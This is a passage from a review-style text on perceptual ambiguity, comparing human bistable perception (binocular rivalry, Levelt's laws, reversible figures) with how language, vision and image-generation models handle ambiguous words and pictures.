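A model can only keep a reading that it has learned. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a model has learned only about the later film, the question has just one answer for that model. The researchers define world ambiguity as the number of correct answers, and model ambiguity as the number that a particular model has learned and can give.

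To estimate model ambiguity, they ask the model to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model then writes a version of the question that has only that answer, such as one that specifies the 1967 film, and answers the new question several times. They count the original answer only if the model reliably returns to it. This check removes many of the invented answers, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes consistently.

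Larger models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving them all. Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at identifying which questions were ambiguous for a particular model. Tang and colleagues count only readings that the model can answer. This criterion is too strict for judging whether a network keeps two interpretations, because a model that can identify two films but cannot name the actor in one of them would count as having a single reading.

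Model ambiguity matters for every experiment in this section. If a small model has never learned the wine sense of "port", its activation will match the harbor sense in every layer, and the model will appear to have fully committed to that reading. Before concluding that a network has selected one reading, an experimenter has to show that it can produce the other in a context that calls for it. Hanna and Mueller's unambiguous sentences are one such check, because replacing "signed" with "arrived" made "was" more likely. Larger models are likely to know more readings, so an experimenter comparing model sizes could mistake knowing more meanings for a greater tendency to keep them open.

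## Binocular rivalry and reversible figures in people

Someone who knows what both animals look like can see either one in the duck-rabbit drawing, but not both at once. After a few seconds, a viewer who sees the duck starts to see the rabbit instead, although the drawing hasn't changed. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, switches in the same way between a cube seen from above and one seen from below. Psychologists call this bistable perception. The losing reading later returns, unlike in the experiments with blended country names.

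### One picture at a time

Researchers have studied perceptual switching most thoroughly in binocular rivalry, where each eye receives a different picture, such as a face on the left and a house on the right. According to Blake and Logothetis (2002), one picture can dominate for several seconds while the other vanishes from awareness, and then the other becomes dominant. Similar switching occurs in hearing, smell and touch. For example, quickly alternating high and low tones can sound like one galloping melody or two separate streams. Huguet and Rinzel (2015), in *Multistability in Perception Dynamics*, find the same characteristics across the senses: the readings exclude each other, a switch always comes eventually, and its timing is irregular.

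People have only limited control over the switches. With long practice they can change the rhythm of rivalry, but even a picture they concentrate on eventually disappears. Safavi, Rolland and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual multistability*, note that rivalry is harder to control than reversible figures are.

The psychologist Willem Levelt measured the timing in the 1960s. Ten people looked at a light disk with one eye and a dark disk with the other, and held down a button whenever they saw the dark one. For nine of them, the average time a disk stayed dominant was about twice the standard deviation. Brascamp, Klink and Levelt (2015), in *The ‘laws’ of binocular rivalry*, give the curve that Levelt fitted to these times, a gamma distribution:

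f(t) = λ(λt)³e^(−λt) / 6

With Levelt's average of 1/λ = 0.65 seconds, the mean duration is 2.6 seconds and the most common is 1.95. The distribution has a long tail, with about 4% of durations exceeding 5.2 seconds. Only 2% are shorter than 0.65 seconds, compared with 22% if a switch were equally likely at every moment. A switch is therefore less likely than usual just after a new percept appears. Other skewed curves fit about as well as the gamma distribution, so the mechanism can't be inferred from the curve's exact form.

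During rivalry, people sometimes see parts of both pictures at once. Large pictures tend to break up into patches, with parts of the face next to parts of the house, and one picture often replaces the other in a wave that spreads from a single point. Very faint pictures can look superimposed. Safavi and colleagues say that researchers have not observed such patchwork with reversible figures, whose readings can't coexist. A mean response of one half during rivalry could come from a patchwork, a superimposition or a mixture of moments in which one picture dominated completely. Averages cause the same problem in networks.

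The hidden picture still has effects. Blake and Logothetis report that sensitivity to a test spot in the suppressed eye falls by 0.3 to 0.5 log units, so the spot must be two to three times as intense to be seen. Staring at tilted lines normally makes upright lines look tilted the other way afterward, and this aftereffect is just as strong when rivalry hides the tilted lines for much of the time. Some early stage of vision evidently continues to process them.

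### Levelt's laws

Levelt also worked out how the switching depends on the strength of the two pictures, which increases with contrast and sharpness. Brascamp and colleagues revised these laws to fit later experiments. In plain words:

1. Strengthening one picture increases the share of time that people see it.
2. Making the two pictures more unequal mainly lengthens the periods in which people see the stronger one.
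3. Making them more unequal also slows the switching.
4. Strengthening both equally speeds up the switching, though this may reverse for very weak pictures.

The first law is now close to a definition, because researchers call a picture strong if people see it more of the time. The third follows from the second, so the second and fourth are the informative ones.

Levelt's original second law stated that strengthening one picture shortens the periods when the other is visible but doesn't change how long the strengthened picture stays visible. Levelt's data supported this, but his experiments kept one picture strong and weakened the other. Later researchers also started with two weak pictures and strengthened one, and found that the strengthened picture stayed visible for longer at a time.

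The revised laws also fit several kinds of bistable perception that don't involve rivalry between the eyes. In one, a flat display of moving dots looks like a sphere turning either left or right. This fit suggests that the forms share some principles, although it doesn't show that they arise in the same place in the brain.

### Inhibition, adaptation and noise

The standard explanation starts with the two competing populations of neurons from the ignition equations and adds a mechanism that makes the dominant population lose its dominance.

 

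Following Huguet and Rinzel, with a simple on/off response in place of the earlier S-shaped one and without self-excitation, the equations for population A are:

τ dr_A/dt = −r_A + H(I_A − v·r_B − g·a_A + n_A)

τ_a da_A/dt = −a_A + r_A

B has the same equations with A and B swapped. The function H is 1 if the sum in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. In that sum, I_A is the input from A's picture, v·r_B is the inhibition A receives from B, g·a_A is adaptation, a kind of fatigue, and n_A is random noise. In the second equation, adaptation builds up while A is active and fades while A is silent, both slowly because τ_a is much longer than τ.

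Set v and g to 1, both inputs to 1.2 and τ_a to 2 seconds, and leave out the noise. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. A is active and inhibits B. B's sum is 1.2 − 1 − a_B, so B stays silent as long as its adaptation is above 0.2.
2. B rests, and its adaptation fades from 0.8 to 0.2. This takes 2.8 seconds, while A's adaptation rises from 0.2 to 0.8.
3. B becomes active and inhibits A. A's sum falls to 1.2 − 1 − 0.8 = −0.6, which silences it, and the cycle repeats with the roles exchanged.

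Other inputs give these results:

| Input to A | Input to B | A dominates for | B dominates for | Switches per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s | 22 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 s | 1.7 s | 35 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.2 s | 3.0 s | 17 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 s | 2.0 s | 27 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.9 s | 2.2 s | 20 |

Strengthening both pictures speeds up the switching, which fits the fourth law. Weakening B mainly lengthens A's periods, which fits the second law. But strengthening A alone slightly shortens A's periods, which contradicts the revised law. Brascamp and colleagues suggest resolving this by assuming that the brain scales each picture's strength by the combined strength of both. In the last row, strengthening A and weakening B by the same amount imitates this scaling, and A's periods grow longer.

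In this example, the suppressed population escapes once it has recovered. A switch could also happen by release, when the dominant population tires so much that it stops firing on its own. Stronger input would then keep that population active longer and slow the switching. The fourth law therefore supports escape, at least for clearly visible pictures.

Without noise, every period has the same length, unlike in people. Noise can also cause switches that adaptation alone would not. If v is 1.3, B's sum never rises above −0.1, so without noise A would stay dominant forever. A random push can activate B, and the size of the push needed falls from about 1.1 just after B has lost to about 0.5 two seconds later. This is why very short periods are rare. Huguet and Rinzel cite several studies that place the brain in this range, where noise triggers the switches but adaptation is almost strong enough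 to cause them alone. If adaptation were much stronger, long periods for one picture would tend to go with long periods for the other, and people show little correlation of this kind.

The model can also produce mixed percepts. *Altering brain dynamics with transcranial random noise stimulation* counts a percept as mixed when the two populations' firing rates differ by less than 0.1. But a difference that small can occur when both populations are active or when neither is, as can a projection share of 0.5.

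### Switching as sampling

On another account, the brain has to infer the cause of an image from incomplete evidence, and for the Necker cube that evidence supports two causes. Suppose the view from above has a probability of 70% and the view from below has 30%. A system that always chose the more likely cause would never switch, while one that sampled causes at random according to these probabilities would see the cube from above about 70% of the time and from below the rest.

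*Circular inference in bistable perception* describes a simple sampling model in which the brain draws one sample and uses it as its expectation for the next draw, so each percept tends to persist. Safavi and colleagues point out that such a brain never has to represent the whole probability distribution, since the probabilities are reflected only in how often each percept occurs.

This explains why a sensible system would switch at all, but the timing is harder to explain. If the chance of a switch depends only on the current percept, the shortest periods are the most common, which is not what Levelt found. *Circular inference in bistable perception* also objects that an accurate estimate takes a very long time because successive samples resemble each other. It proposes instead a network where expectations and evidence feed back into each other, so the brain counts the same information more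 than once and becomes overconfident in one reading.

Sampling and adaptation may describe the same process. Reichert, Series and Storkey (2011), in *Unifying low-level mechanistic and high-level Bayesian explanations of bistable perceptions*, used deep Boltzmann machines, artificial networks that generate data like those they learned from, and found that adaptation can improve the sampling. A sampler can get stuck on one interpretation for a long time, and fatigue pushes it toward the other. Pastukhov, García-Rodríguez and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-stable perception balances stability and sensitivity*, see a similar benefit in people, whose perception has to be stable enough to be useful but able to change when the world does.

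### Which neurons follow the percept?

The pictures stay the same during rivalry, so if a neuron's activity changes with the percept, that activity reflects more than the input. In the 1990s, David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis recorded from monkeys that had learned to report which picture they saw. The proportion of neurons that followed the percept increased along the visual pathway. In early areas, many neurons instead fired more when rivalry hid the picture they preferred. In the temporal lobe, which recognizes objects, nearly 90% of selective neurons followed the percept.

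Those monkeys had to report what they saw, so activity further forward in the brain could reflect the decision or movement involved in reporting. In 2014, Frässle and colleagues addressed this in people by showing stripes moving left to one eye and right to the other, as *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* recounts. The eyes involuntarily follow the motion a person perceives, so the researchers could use eye movements instead of button presses to track perception. They compared rivalry with a replay in which the pictures really changed. When people watched without reporting, the extra frontal activity during rivalry almost disappeared.

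The result suggests that the frontal cortex doesn't drive the switches, but it is weaker evidence about whether the frontal cortex represents the winning picture. People also see one picture after another in the replay, so the comparison would cancel out activity that represented the current picture. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a critical review from 2022, concludes that none of the best-known early studies of this kind clearly shows that frontal activity is a by-product of reporting.

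In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022) recorded from prefrontal neurons in two macaques that had never learned to report their percepts. Each eye saw stripes or dots moving up or down, and eye movements again revealed the percept. Of the units (single neurons, or a few that the electrode can't separate) that preferred one direction, 76% fired more on average while the monkey perceived that direction during rivalry. The difference was statistically significant in 40%, and in 87% of the most selective units.

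A classifier trained on trials in which the motion really changed could also tell which direction the monkey perceived during rivalry, with up to 95% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The winning motion therefore produces much the same prefrontal activity as it would without a rival. The similar test in a neural network is whether the activation for a blend of two countries ends up close to the activation for one country alone. Neurons with opposite preferences were often close together, which may explain why brain scans miss the change, since one group can become more active as the other becomes less active.

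The classifier might be decoding eye movements rather than perception. In a control experiment without rivalry, the monkeys kept their eyes still, and the classifier could still decode the direction of motion. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these neurons carry both visual and eye-movement signals. They analyzed periods in which the eye movements indicated a stable percept, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex switches abruptly. Decoding activity from periods of mixed perception would be a harder test.

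The suppressed picture may still be represented in the temporal lobe. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, showed macaques a face in one eye and a taco in the other. Each picture had its own jumping fixation mark, and the mark that a monkey followed showed which picture it saw. The activity of many neurons in the temporal lobe changed with the percept, but the researchers could also decode the suppressed picture on single trials. Kapoor and colleagues found little trace of the suppressed motion in the prefrontal cortex. However, a classifier that only has to choose between two directions can be right even if the suppressed one is still weakly present.

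In a newer no-report experiment on what starts a switch, *The neural correlates of conscious visual perception in the frontal cortex* found slow prefrontal activity that predicted spontaneous switches but not physical changes of the picture. This is evidence against the idea that the frontal cortex only reacts to switches, although activity that precedes a switch does not necessarily cause it.

### Several readings before the first percept

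In rivalry, two readings can compete after a person has seen both. *Ambiguity and Reentrant Processing in Object Detection*, a 2025 review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that readings also compete before a person sees anything, even in pictures that don't seem ambiguous.

*Semantic Expectation Effects on Object Detection* describes some of the experiments in this field, which use a rectangle divided by a wavy border. One side of the border traces part of a familiar object. Viewers see the object only if they assign the border to that side, and the other side then looks like a shapeless background. The review concludes that the brain activates several interpretations and their meanings at high levels before the viewer detects an object. Inhibition between the interpretations then settles the competition, helped by signals that return from later to earlier stages.

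If this is right, workspace theory's description of a graded early stage is too simple. An unconscious reading could include the object's meaning as well as its edges and colors. A definite percept would also be poor evidence that the brain considered only one reading.

*Mid-level perceptual features, and not ambiguity, accelerate access to awareness* (2026) measured how long pictures took to become visible when a flickering pattern in the other eye hid them. Ambiguous pictures did not become visible faster than unambiguous ones, and the study suggests that the brain may resolve this kind of ambiguity only once the person is conscious of the picture. But this is weak evidence, because two readings could both be active without making a picture easier to detect.

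### Sentences that flip

The reading of a sentence can also reverse. "The chicken is ready to eat" can mean that the chicken is hungry or that it is cooked. Ortego (2018) tested whether such a reversal resembles that of a picture, using the reversal negativity, a brain wave that appears when a figure like the Necker cube flips.

Scientific American's *Your Brain Sees Ambiguous Language as a Type of Illusion* describes a study in which people saw an ambiguous picture or sentence, then a clue that allowed only one reading, and reported whether their interpretation had flipped. A similar signal accompanied both kinds of reversal, but it came from the visual cortex for pictures and from the frontal lobes for sentences. The article presents this as evidence of a common circuit, but the different locations fit at least as well with separate circuits that perform a similar operation.

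These reversals also differ from rivalry because the clue gave people new evidence that forced them to revise their reading, much as "was" does in a garden-path sentence. The experiment doesn't show that a sentence left on the screen would alternate every few seconds.

### What a single forward pass can reproduce

A language model that settles on one country shares some features of bistable perception, but not those that depend on a previous state, because a single pass doesn't have one.

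| Feature | In people | In one forward pass | In repeated or long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A winner | Usually | Yes, for country blends | Yes |
| Bimodality | Across moments with the same stimulus | Only across different inputs | Across random choices of words |
| Exclusion | Strong in experience, incomplete in the brain | Possible | Possible |
| Hysteresis | Yes | No | Possible, through earlier text |
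| Alternation | Every few seconds | No sustained alternation | Possible |
| Adaptation | Yes | No lasting fatigue | Text or software can imitate it |

Hysteresis means that the outcome depends on the previous state. The equations above show this when adaptation is removed and the two inputs add up to 1.6. If the mixture shifts slowly from A to B, the winner changes when B supplies 62.5% of the input. On the way back, it changes only when B's share has fallen to 37.5%. Between these points, the same mixture can have either outcome. In separate forward passes, a blend with a given α produces the same result whichever blend came before it, so the curve is the same in both directions.

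A network could show hysteresis within one text, because attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. An experimenter could put a series of blends into a single prompt, each with slightly more of country A, and then repeat the series in reverse. If the model's reading changed only at a larger share of the new country than it would without the earlier blends, the previous reading would be persisting. If it changed at a smaller share, the effect would look more like adaptation.

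Alternation is harder to fit into one forward pass. A stack of layers can imitate a loop for a limited number of steps, so someone could build a network that switches readings once or twice in a pass. But if each layer covered 10 milliseconds of the model above, the first period of dominance would take about 280 layers. An 80-layer network would cover only 0.8 seconds and finish before the first switch. Ordinary training also gives a network no obvious reason to choose a reading and then abandon it without new evidence.

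A forward pass is more like the start of rivalry than the switching that follows. When an experimenter briefly flashes horizontal stripes to one eye and vertical stripes to the other, people see a grid. Levelt estimated that one eye's contours need 100 to 200 milliseconds to take over. Similarly, Claude's early layers carry a mixture of countries, and its later layers carry one. The resemblance is limited because later layers can't change earlier ones, whereas rivalry even weakens the pupil's response to a flash in the suppressed eye.

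Repeated sampling restores some of the randomness. If a model gives "duck" and "rabbit" a probability of 50% each, software that picks words at random will produce both over many runs. This resembles the sampling account of perception, except that the model computes the whole distribution and the software makes the choice outside the network. The timing of switches also differs. If the runs are independent, half of the streaks of one answer end after a single run, while very short periods are rare in people. If each answer repeated the last one 80% of the time, the average streak would lengthen to five runs, but a streak of one would still be the most common. For the most common streak to be longer, the system needs some record of how long the current reading has lasted.

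A long output can contain that record, since the model can attend to everything it has already written. Some text-generation software also lowers the scores of words that have appeared before, which works much like adaptation. A model asked to keep reporting what it sees in a reversible picture could therefore write a convincing series of switches, but it could also do so by imitating the many human descriptions of such switches in its training text. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to check whether the model's internal representation of the picture changes at each reported switch or only the words do.

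## Ambiguous pictures in artificial networks

In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed the duck-rabbit to nine small open multimodal models (MLLMs), which take a picture and a text as input and answer in text. After a single look, the models nearly always named one animal, as people do. But in the model that the researchers examined most closely, the internal representation of the picture contained both animals.

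### One animal at a time

Five of the nine models belong to the LLaVA family. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into several hundred vectors, one for each small patch, and a language model processes the vectors as if they were tokens.

The duck-rabbit is famous enough that a model might have learned what to say about it from the web. None of the models identified it as an illusion when asked for a general description, but it could still have been in their training data. Takatsuki and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make 50 new figures that look like a duck's head in one orientation and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. They kept only figures in which a separate AI model recognized the duck in one view and the rabbit in the other. They also made control pictures with a duck and a rabbit side by side, or with just one of them.

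The prompt was "List every animal in the image, each in one word", and the answer had to begin with "I see a". The researchers collected the most likely continuations and calculated the share of their total probability that went to those naming more than one animal. They also asked, as a separate question, how many objects the picture contained. The table gives the ranges across the five LLaVA models.

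| Picture | Probability of answering "1" object | Share naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 0.88–0.99 | 0–7% |
| New duck-rabbit figures | 0.88–0.99 | 0–12% |
| Raven-bear | 0.18–0.94 | 0–51% |
| Duck and rabbit side by side | 0–0.03 | 98–100% |

The models could list two animals when there were two, so a general tendency to avoid lists doesn't explain their single answers to the ambiguous figures. The new figures produced almost the same results as the famous one, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation.

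The models may name only one animal because they follow a rule that one object gets one name, which would produce single answers without any competition between percepts. Their answers to the raven-bear drawing fit this explanation. In the duck-rabbit, both animals occupy the same region, while in the raven-bear they can be seen as occupying different ones. Three of the models were less confident that the raven-bear showed a single object, and these three gave 43–51% of the probability to answers that named both animals. The other two counted one object and named one animal.

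An intervention by Takatsuki and colleagues supports this. They took single patch vectors from a picture with two animals and inserted them into the model as it processed an ambiguous figure. A few of these patches made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". In one of the five models, though, some patches affected the "and" but hardly changed the count, so the count isn't the only factor. Telling the models "There are two animals" raised the share of answers naming several animals to between 37% and 56% in two models but barely changed it in three others.

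### Turning the picture or adding a hint

Rotating a figure changes the input gradually, much like adjusting the mixing weight for blends, but keeps the picture intact at every angle. All five LLaVA models favored the duck when the famous duck-rabbit drawing was upright and the rabbit after a slight rotation. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 new figures also had a clear angle at which the answer reversed. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each figure's results to locate that angle, but did not use the curves to compare how steep the switch was.

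A red circle drawn on the picture had a similar effect. In the LLaVA models, a circle near the rabbit's mouth favored the rabbit and one near the beak favored the duck. People look at roughly these places when they see each animal. The pattern was less consistent in the other four models, possibly because the LLaVA models share an image encoder that is sensitive to such circles.

Text hints also influenced the model's reading, but only if the picture supported them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hints such as "It starts with 'r'" raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the ambiguous figures. On pictures that showed only the other animal, that probability stayed between 0.03 and 0.05. The hint "It's Easter" favored the rabbit, as it does in people.

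### Both animals inside the model

Takatsuki and colleagues measured how much each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B contributed to the scores of "bird" and "rabbit". Both scores rose sharply from about layer 20 of 32 and continued to compete until the output. This alone is weak evidence of two readings, since a picture of an animal might raise the score of any animal word. The researchers found stronger evidence in the image patches. The logit lens decoded some patches as "bird" and others as "rabbit", and erasing the patches for one animal reduced the probability of that animal's name to nearly zero.

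The readings therefore coexisted at different positions, and the model's answer drew on both sets of patches. This resembles the patchwork of binocular rivalry more than anything people report with reversible figures. Commitment in the sense used for Claude's country names required both readings to compete at one position, so an answer that names only one animal can't establish it. However, the patch maps don't show whether a reading lasted. A patch counted as "bird" if that word reached a probability of 10% at any layer, and the reading could have faded in later layers.

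Rotation and red circles changed the balance between "bird" and "rabbit" patches, and the model's answer broadly shifted with it. The researchers expected text hints to direct the model's attention to different patches, but this accounted for only about 3% of the effect. The hint mostly acted within the text, and its information reached the last token between layers 15 and 20. In LLaVA's usual prompt format, the picture comes before the text, so causal masking prevents a hint from changing the model's representation of the picture, even when the hint changes the answer from "duck" to "rabbit".

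That is a reason to distrust any series of switches such a model might report. Takatsuki and colleagues did not test for switching because the models encode a picture only once. They argue that a different answer after "look again" would not count as a perceptual switch. They suggest studying models that can crop or zoom in on a picture, since these take in new visual evidence as they go.

### What has changed since 2024

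An earlier study, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024), concluded that models resemble people less closely. It tested twelve models on 29 ambiguous pictures, including the Necker cube and Rubin's vase, which can also look like two faces. For each picture, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the two possible labels. Most models clearly favored one, usually the faces, the duck rather than the rabbit, and the cube seen from above.

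These preferences matched people's first impressions poorly. The comparison used only three people, all students at an American institution, but the researchers also had results from 70 participants who viewed eight versions of Rubin's vase. These participants tended to see the vase in two versions, while the models did not favor it in either.

Language seemed to affect the models' preferences more than the picture did. Changes in brightness and color had little effect on most models, and preferences mostly held even when the strongest changes left the image monochrome. Two models trained on the same pictures and captions but built on different language models had nearly opposite preferences for some pictures. Changing the prompt also had a large effect on some models' preferences.

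The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that rotation matters and that models generally report one reading. Panagopoulou and colleagues looked for human-like preferences across many pictures and mostly didn't find them, while Takatsuki and colleagues looked for two specific features of human reports and found them. Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-13B. In the 2024 study it was one of the few models with fairly balanced preferences between labels, but in the 2026 study it named only one animal in practically all its answers to the duck-rabbit. These results are compatible because a model can have nearly equal preferences for two readings and still give only one at a time.

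The main change is in the methods, which now include new figures, matched controls and measurements inside the network. The models are still small and date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from either study how the much larger multimodal models of 2026 respond.

### Two photographs in a tenth of a second

In the duck-rabbit drawing, the same lines form both animals. When two photographs are averaged pixel by pixel, each object keeps its own lines, and the blend looks like a double exposure. Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) used such blends in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images* to compare people with VGG19, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

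The researchers made 90 blends from 180 photographs and showed them to 600 people online for 100 milliseconds each, too briefly for eye movements to help. Participants typed what they had seen. Some saw blends made by another method, described below. The network gave a probability for every category, and they counted a photograph as recognized if any of the network's top five categories for that photograph alone were also in its top five for the blend.

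| Recognized | People | VGG19, top five | VGG19, top two | VGG19, top five with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 70.5% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Both | 6.0% | 17.4% | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| Neither | 23.2% | 6.0% | 21.4% | 20.6% |

People and VGG19 usually recognized only one photograph, and a second network, ResNet, gave similar results. Both networks only pass information forward, so picking one photograph doesn't require feedback. The rates for "both" and "neither" are less informative because they depend heavily on how many categories count. The close match in the last column is partly due to Gruber and colleagues choosing the amount of noise that best reproduced the human results.

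When people and VGG19 each recognized only one photograph, they chose the same one 79% of the time. Some of this agreement comes from the strength of the edges in each photograph, which predicted the network's choice in 77% of cases and people's in 74%. If edge strength were all they had in common and their choices were otherwise independent, they would agree about 63% of the time, so they evidently share more than that. However, colorful photographs had an advantage only with the network, and contrast mattered more for people.

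People and VGG19 differed even more on a second kind of blend. Any picture can be broken down into waves, each with a strength and a position. The researchers combined the strengths from one photograph with the positions from another. People recognized the photograph that supplied the positions in 55% of trials and never recognized the other one. VGG19 recognized the photograph that supplied the positions in 36% of trials and recognized neither photograph in 60%.

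*Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compared people with ten networks on ordinary pictures. Shorter exposures didn't make people's errors more like the networks', even though they gave feedback in the brain less time to act. People already agreed with each other about which pictures were difficult after 17 milliseconds. The differences therefore seem to arise early, and adding feedback to a network may not remove them.

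### Few measurements of blends layer by layer

Gruber and colleagues also looked for the layer at which VGG19 settles on one reading. They correlated each layer's response to a blend with its responses to the winning and losing photographs. The correlation with the winner was slightly higher from the first layers, but the gap became much larger only in the last three of the 24 layers they counted, much later than the sharpening in Claude.

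The late increase is partly automatic, because the researchers defined the winner by the network's output. But the architecture may also delay the choice. VGG19's earlier layers preserve the positions of objects in the picture, so two objects can partly coexist there. The last three layers combine information from all positions to choose a category, so objects in different corners first compete directly there. The experiment used only equal blends, so it can't show whether the response becomes steeper with depth.

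Few other studies have measured how networks process blended pictures layer by layer, and apparently none have done so for vision transformers, which now underlie most image encoders. A related study, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), tested how well probes could tell objects from their background at each layer. On natural images, accuracy rose over the first few layers and peaked around the middle of the network. On harder artificial images, probes on the early layers performed at about chance, so their success on natural images probably relied on superficial cues. The study shows where information about figure and ground becomes readable, but it does not show whether the network chooses between two possible assignments.

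The missing experiment would be simple to run. One could blend two photographs in small steps, feed the blends to a vision transformer, and calculate the projection share and transition width at every layer and patch. This would show whether all patches settle on the same photograph and whether they do so together. The same measurements would also work for the graded-contrast test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed for Claude, with contrast in place of the mixing weight.

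### Context that amplifies one reading

Some researchers have built networks specifically to resolve ambiguity. In Islah, Etter and colleagues (2023), *Learning to combine top-down context and feed-forward representations under ambiguity*, the design comes from the pyramidal neurons of the cortex, which receive sensory signals near the cell body and signals from higher areas on distant branches. Each artificial neuron accordingly has a sensory input b and a context input a, which it combines as follows:

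activity = max(0, b) × (1 + max(0, a))

Suppose a handwritten character could be a 4 or a 9, and the neurons for the two digits each respond with b = 1. If the context favors 9 and gives its neuron a = 2, that neuron's activity rises to 3, while the neuron for 4 stays at 1. A neuron for 7 with b = 0 stays silent whatever the context, so context can't create a reading that the picture doesn't support. The text hints had a similar limit in LLaVA.

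Context can't suppress anything either, because the second factor is never below 1. The losing reading keeps its original strength and loses only by comparison, when a later stage picks the most likely digit. The network therefore selects one reading without excluding the other, although workspace theory requires exclusion.

Islah and colleagues tested the design on model-generated characters that a classifier rated as nearly 50% one digit and 50% another. Without context, the network picked the intended digit 46.3% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two at random. With matching context, accuracy rose to 98.5%.

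That increase is less impressive than it sounds because the context in this test directly named the correct digit. Learning when to ignore the context was harder. The network could do this because its context branch also received the network's initial reading of the picture. When the character was clear and the context named a different digit, accuracy was still 96.0%. In these cases, using separate branches improved accuracy by only about 1.9 percentage points over networks that received both inputs in one place.

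Adding the two inputs worked better than multiplying them when the context was right, but multiplying worked better when the context contradicted a clear picture, so choosing between them involves a trade-off when the context is uncertain. Either way, the network corrects its first reading once and then stops, and nothing in the design would make it go back to the other digit later.

### Rhythms that keep a network searching

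A network that alternates between readings needs a mechanism to end each one. In the standard model of rivalry, fatigue and noise do this. Mostafa, Müller and Indiveri (2015), in *Rhythmic inhibition allows neural networks to search for maximally consistent states*, used a regular rhythm of inhibition instead.

The network consists of small circuits in which several populations of neurons compete and one wins. An inhibitory signal, similar to the brain's gamma rhythm, shuts down each circuit dozens of times per second. Whenever the inhibition lifts, the competition starts again. A slow current left over from the previous round favors the last winner, so the same population wins again if the circuit receives no other input.

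Connections between the circuits encode which choices are compatible. But one circuit can influence another only if it is active while the other is choosing, and the circuits run at slightly different frequencies. If one runs at 50 cycles per second and another at 49, for example, they line up once a second. With many circuits, the set of connections that have an effect keeps changing and never exactly repeats.

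Mostafa and colleagues proved that such a network can come to rest only in a state that satisfies all its constraints. In their demonstration, the network solved a hard Sudoku puzzle in all 100 attempts. If the constraints conflict, the network never comes to rest, and it spends more of its time in states that violate fewer constraints.

The researchers trained six connected circuits, each of which could represent six orientations, by giving them all the same orientation at once. This training made the connections favor agreement among the circuits. They then set one input to 45 degrees and another to 135. No state could match both inputs and keep the circuits in agreement, so the network alternated between the two orientations, reproducing rivalry. When two inputs were at 135 degrees, it spent more time on that orientation, in line with the first of Levelt's laws. An untrained network mostly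 wandered among states in which the circuits disagreed.

To compare the timing of the model's switches with people's, Mostafa and colleagues added a decision circuit that slowly accumulated evidence from the other circuits. The durations of its percepts followed a gamma distribution that largely agreed with human data. As with other models of rivalry, this fit provides little evidence about the mechanism, and the added circuit probably helped by filtering out very brief switches. The model's more distinctive result is that irregular switching requires neither noise nor fatigue. The model also makes the testable prediction that people's percepts should switch faster when the relative timing of gamma rhythms in different parts of the visual cortex changes faster.

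### Two bats in one picture

Image generators have the opposite task of turning an ambiguous word into a picture. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) reports that, when given the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew both the animal and a baseball bat in 11 of 12 pictures. Across 17 such prompts, both senses appeared in about 80% of the pictures.

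Rassin and colleagues had chosen these prompts to produce the effect. Most of the words produced only one meaning on their own, so the researchers had to add context that suited the less common one. "Fan" by itself produced the cooling device, while "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both the device and a sports fan. A more specific phrase such as "fruit bat" generally prevented the duplication.

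*Schrödinger's Bat* (White and Cotterell, 2022) proposed an explanation based on how these generators use text. A program called CLIP turns the prompt into vectors. The generator then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the vectors. If the vector for "bat" is a sum of the vectors for its two meanings, both meanings can influence the picture at every step. The picture can then show both objects, whereas a translation program with the same vector would eventually have to print a single word.

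White and Cotterell tested the first part of this explanation on Stable Diffusion, a smaller generator, by averaging the encodings of two unrelated prompts, such as "dog" and "lake". This is the same method as the country blends with α = 0.5, except that it mixes the vectors after the text encoder has processed them, so the encoder cannot settle on one. Both objects appeared in 41.5% of the pictures, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. These figures come from pairs that they had already seen produce both objects, so they show that the generator can draw both but not how often it would for a random pair.

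"Cat" and "dog" instead produced a creature that was part cat and part dog. White and Cotterell suggest that similar concepts share directions in the encoding, so adding them mixes them, while unrelated concepts stay separate.

For the second part of the explanation, they estimated a direction for each sense of an ambiguous word by comparing sentences such as "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker" with a neutral one. Removing one sense from the encoding and strengthening the other changed which bat the generator drew. The two senses must therefore be at least partly separable in the text encoding, and nothing later in the generator forces it to draw only one.

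Newer image generators still draw both senses of an ambiguous word, though not often when the prompt is a single word. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 ambiguous words to eleven open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux 1, and made 50 pictures per word with each. Crowd workers found more than one sense in about 5% of the pictures. The rate did not depend on model size. CogView 4 had the lowest rate, but it often drew neither sense, so it may have avoided drawing both mainly by not following the prompt.

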